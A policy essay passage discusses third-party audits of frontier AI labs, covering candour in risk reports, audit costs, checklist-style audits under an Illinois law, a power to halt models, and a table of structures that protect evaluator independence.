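Labs might become less candid if their private reports could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic was franker in its private risk report than in the public one about how much AI had sped up its research, and lawyers might advise against putting such statements in writing. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by exempting false statements that a lab made reasonably and in good faith. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can often avoid a penalty, and a similar rule could protect labs that disclose problems early, as long as they still had to fix them.

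Audits could also favour the largest companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. The Illinois threshold spares smaller developers, so the burden would be heaviest just above it. Even there the burden would be small, so this seems a weaker objection than the one about candour. Licensing might do more to entrench existing evaluators, because it is hard to demonstrate competence without having already worked at a lab. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund to help newcomers.

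A more serious possibility is that audits become a formality. Both papers warn that auditors could end up working through checklists, and the Illinois Act gives labs a reason to make the checklist easy, because the audit tests whether a lab has followed a framework that the lab itself wrote. The law may therefore reward vague promises. An auditor can check whether a lab kept a promise to shut off a model within an hour of losing the ability to monitor it, but can hardly find that a lab broke a promise to "respond appropriately". The Act also tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, though the field has few of them. The FRONTIER Act would have CAISI develop standards, which could fix both problems if they set a minimum for what labs must promise.

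A power to halt models would give an evaluator's findings consequences, but it wouldn't make the evaluator more independent. Labs would probably put more pressure on the evaluator, since they have far more reason to influence a report that could stop a launch. A government that creates this power would therefore need the other protections even more.

| Structure | Threat it reduces | Threat it leaves |
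|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the evaluator | Self-interest: the lab can't shop for leniency | Familiarity, if all the candidates belong to the same circle |
| Pooled payment | Self-interest: no single lab controls the evaluator's income | Intimidation, if labs still control access |
| Guaranteed access | Intimidation: a lab can't shut out a critic | Familiarity; retaliation against employees who talk |
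| Publication rights | Intimidation: a lab can't bury a report | Self-interest: an evaluator may soften its own report to be invited back |
| Rotation | Familiarity with lab staff | Self-review, if newcomers inherit their predecessors' methods |
| Oversight of auditors | Self-review and advocacy: somebody else checks the work | The overseer's own ties to industry or politicians |
| Power to halt a model | None, but findings have consequences | Intimidation, which may get worse |
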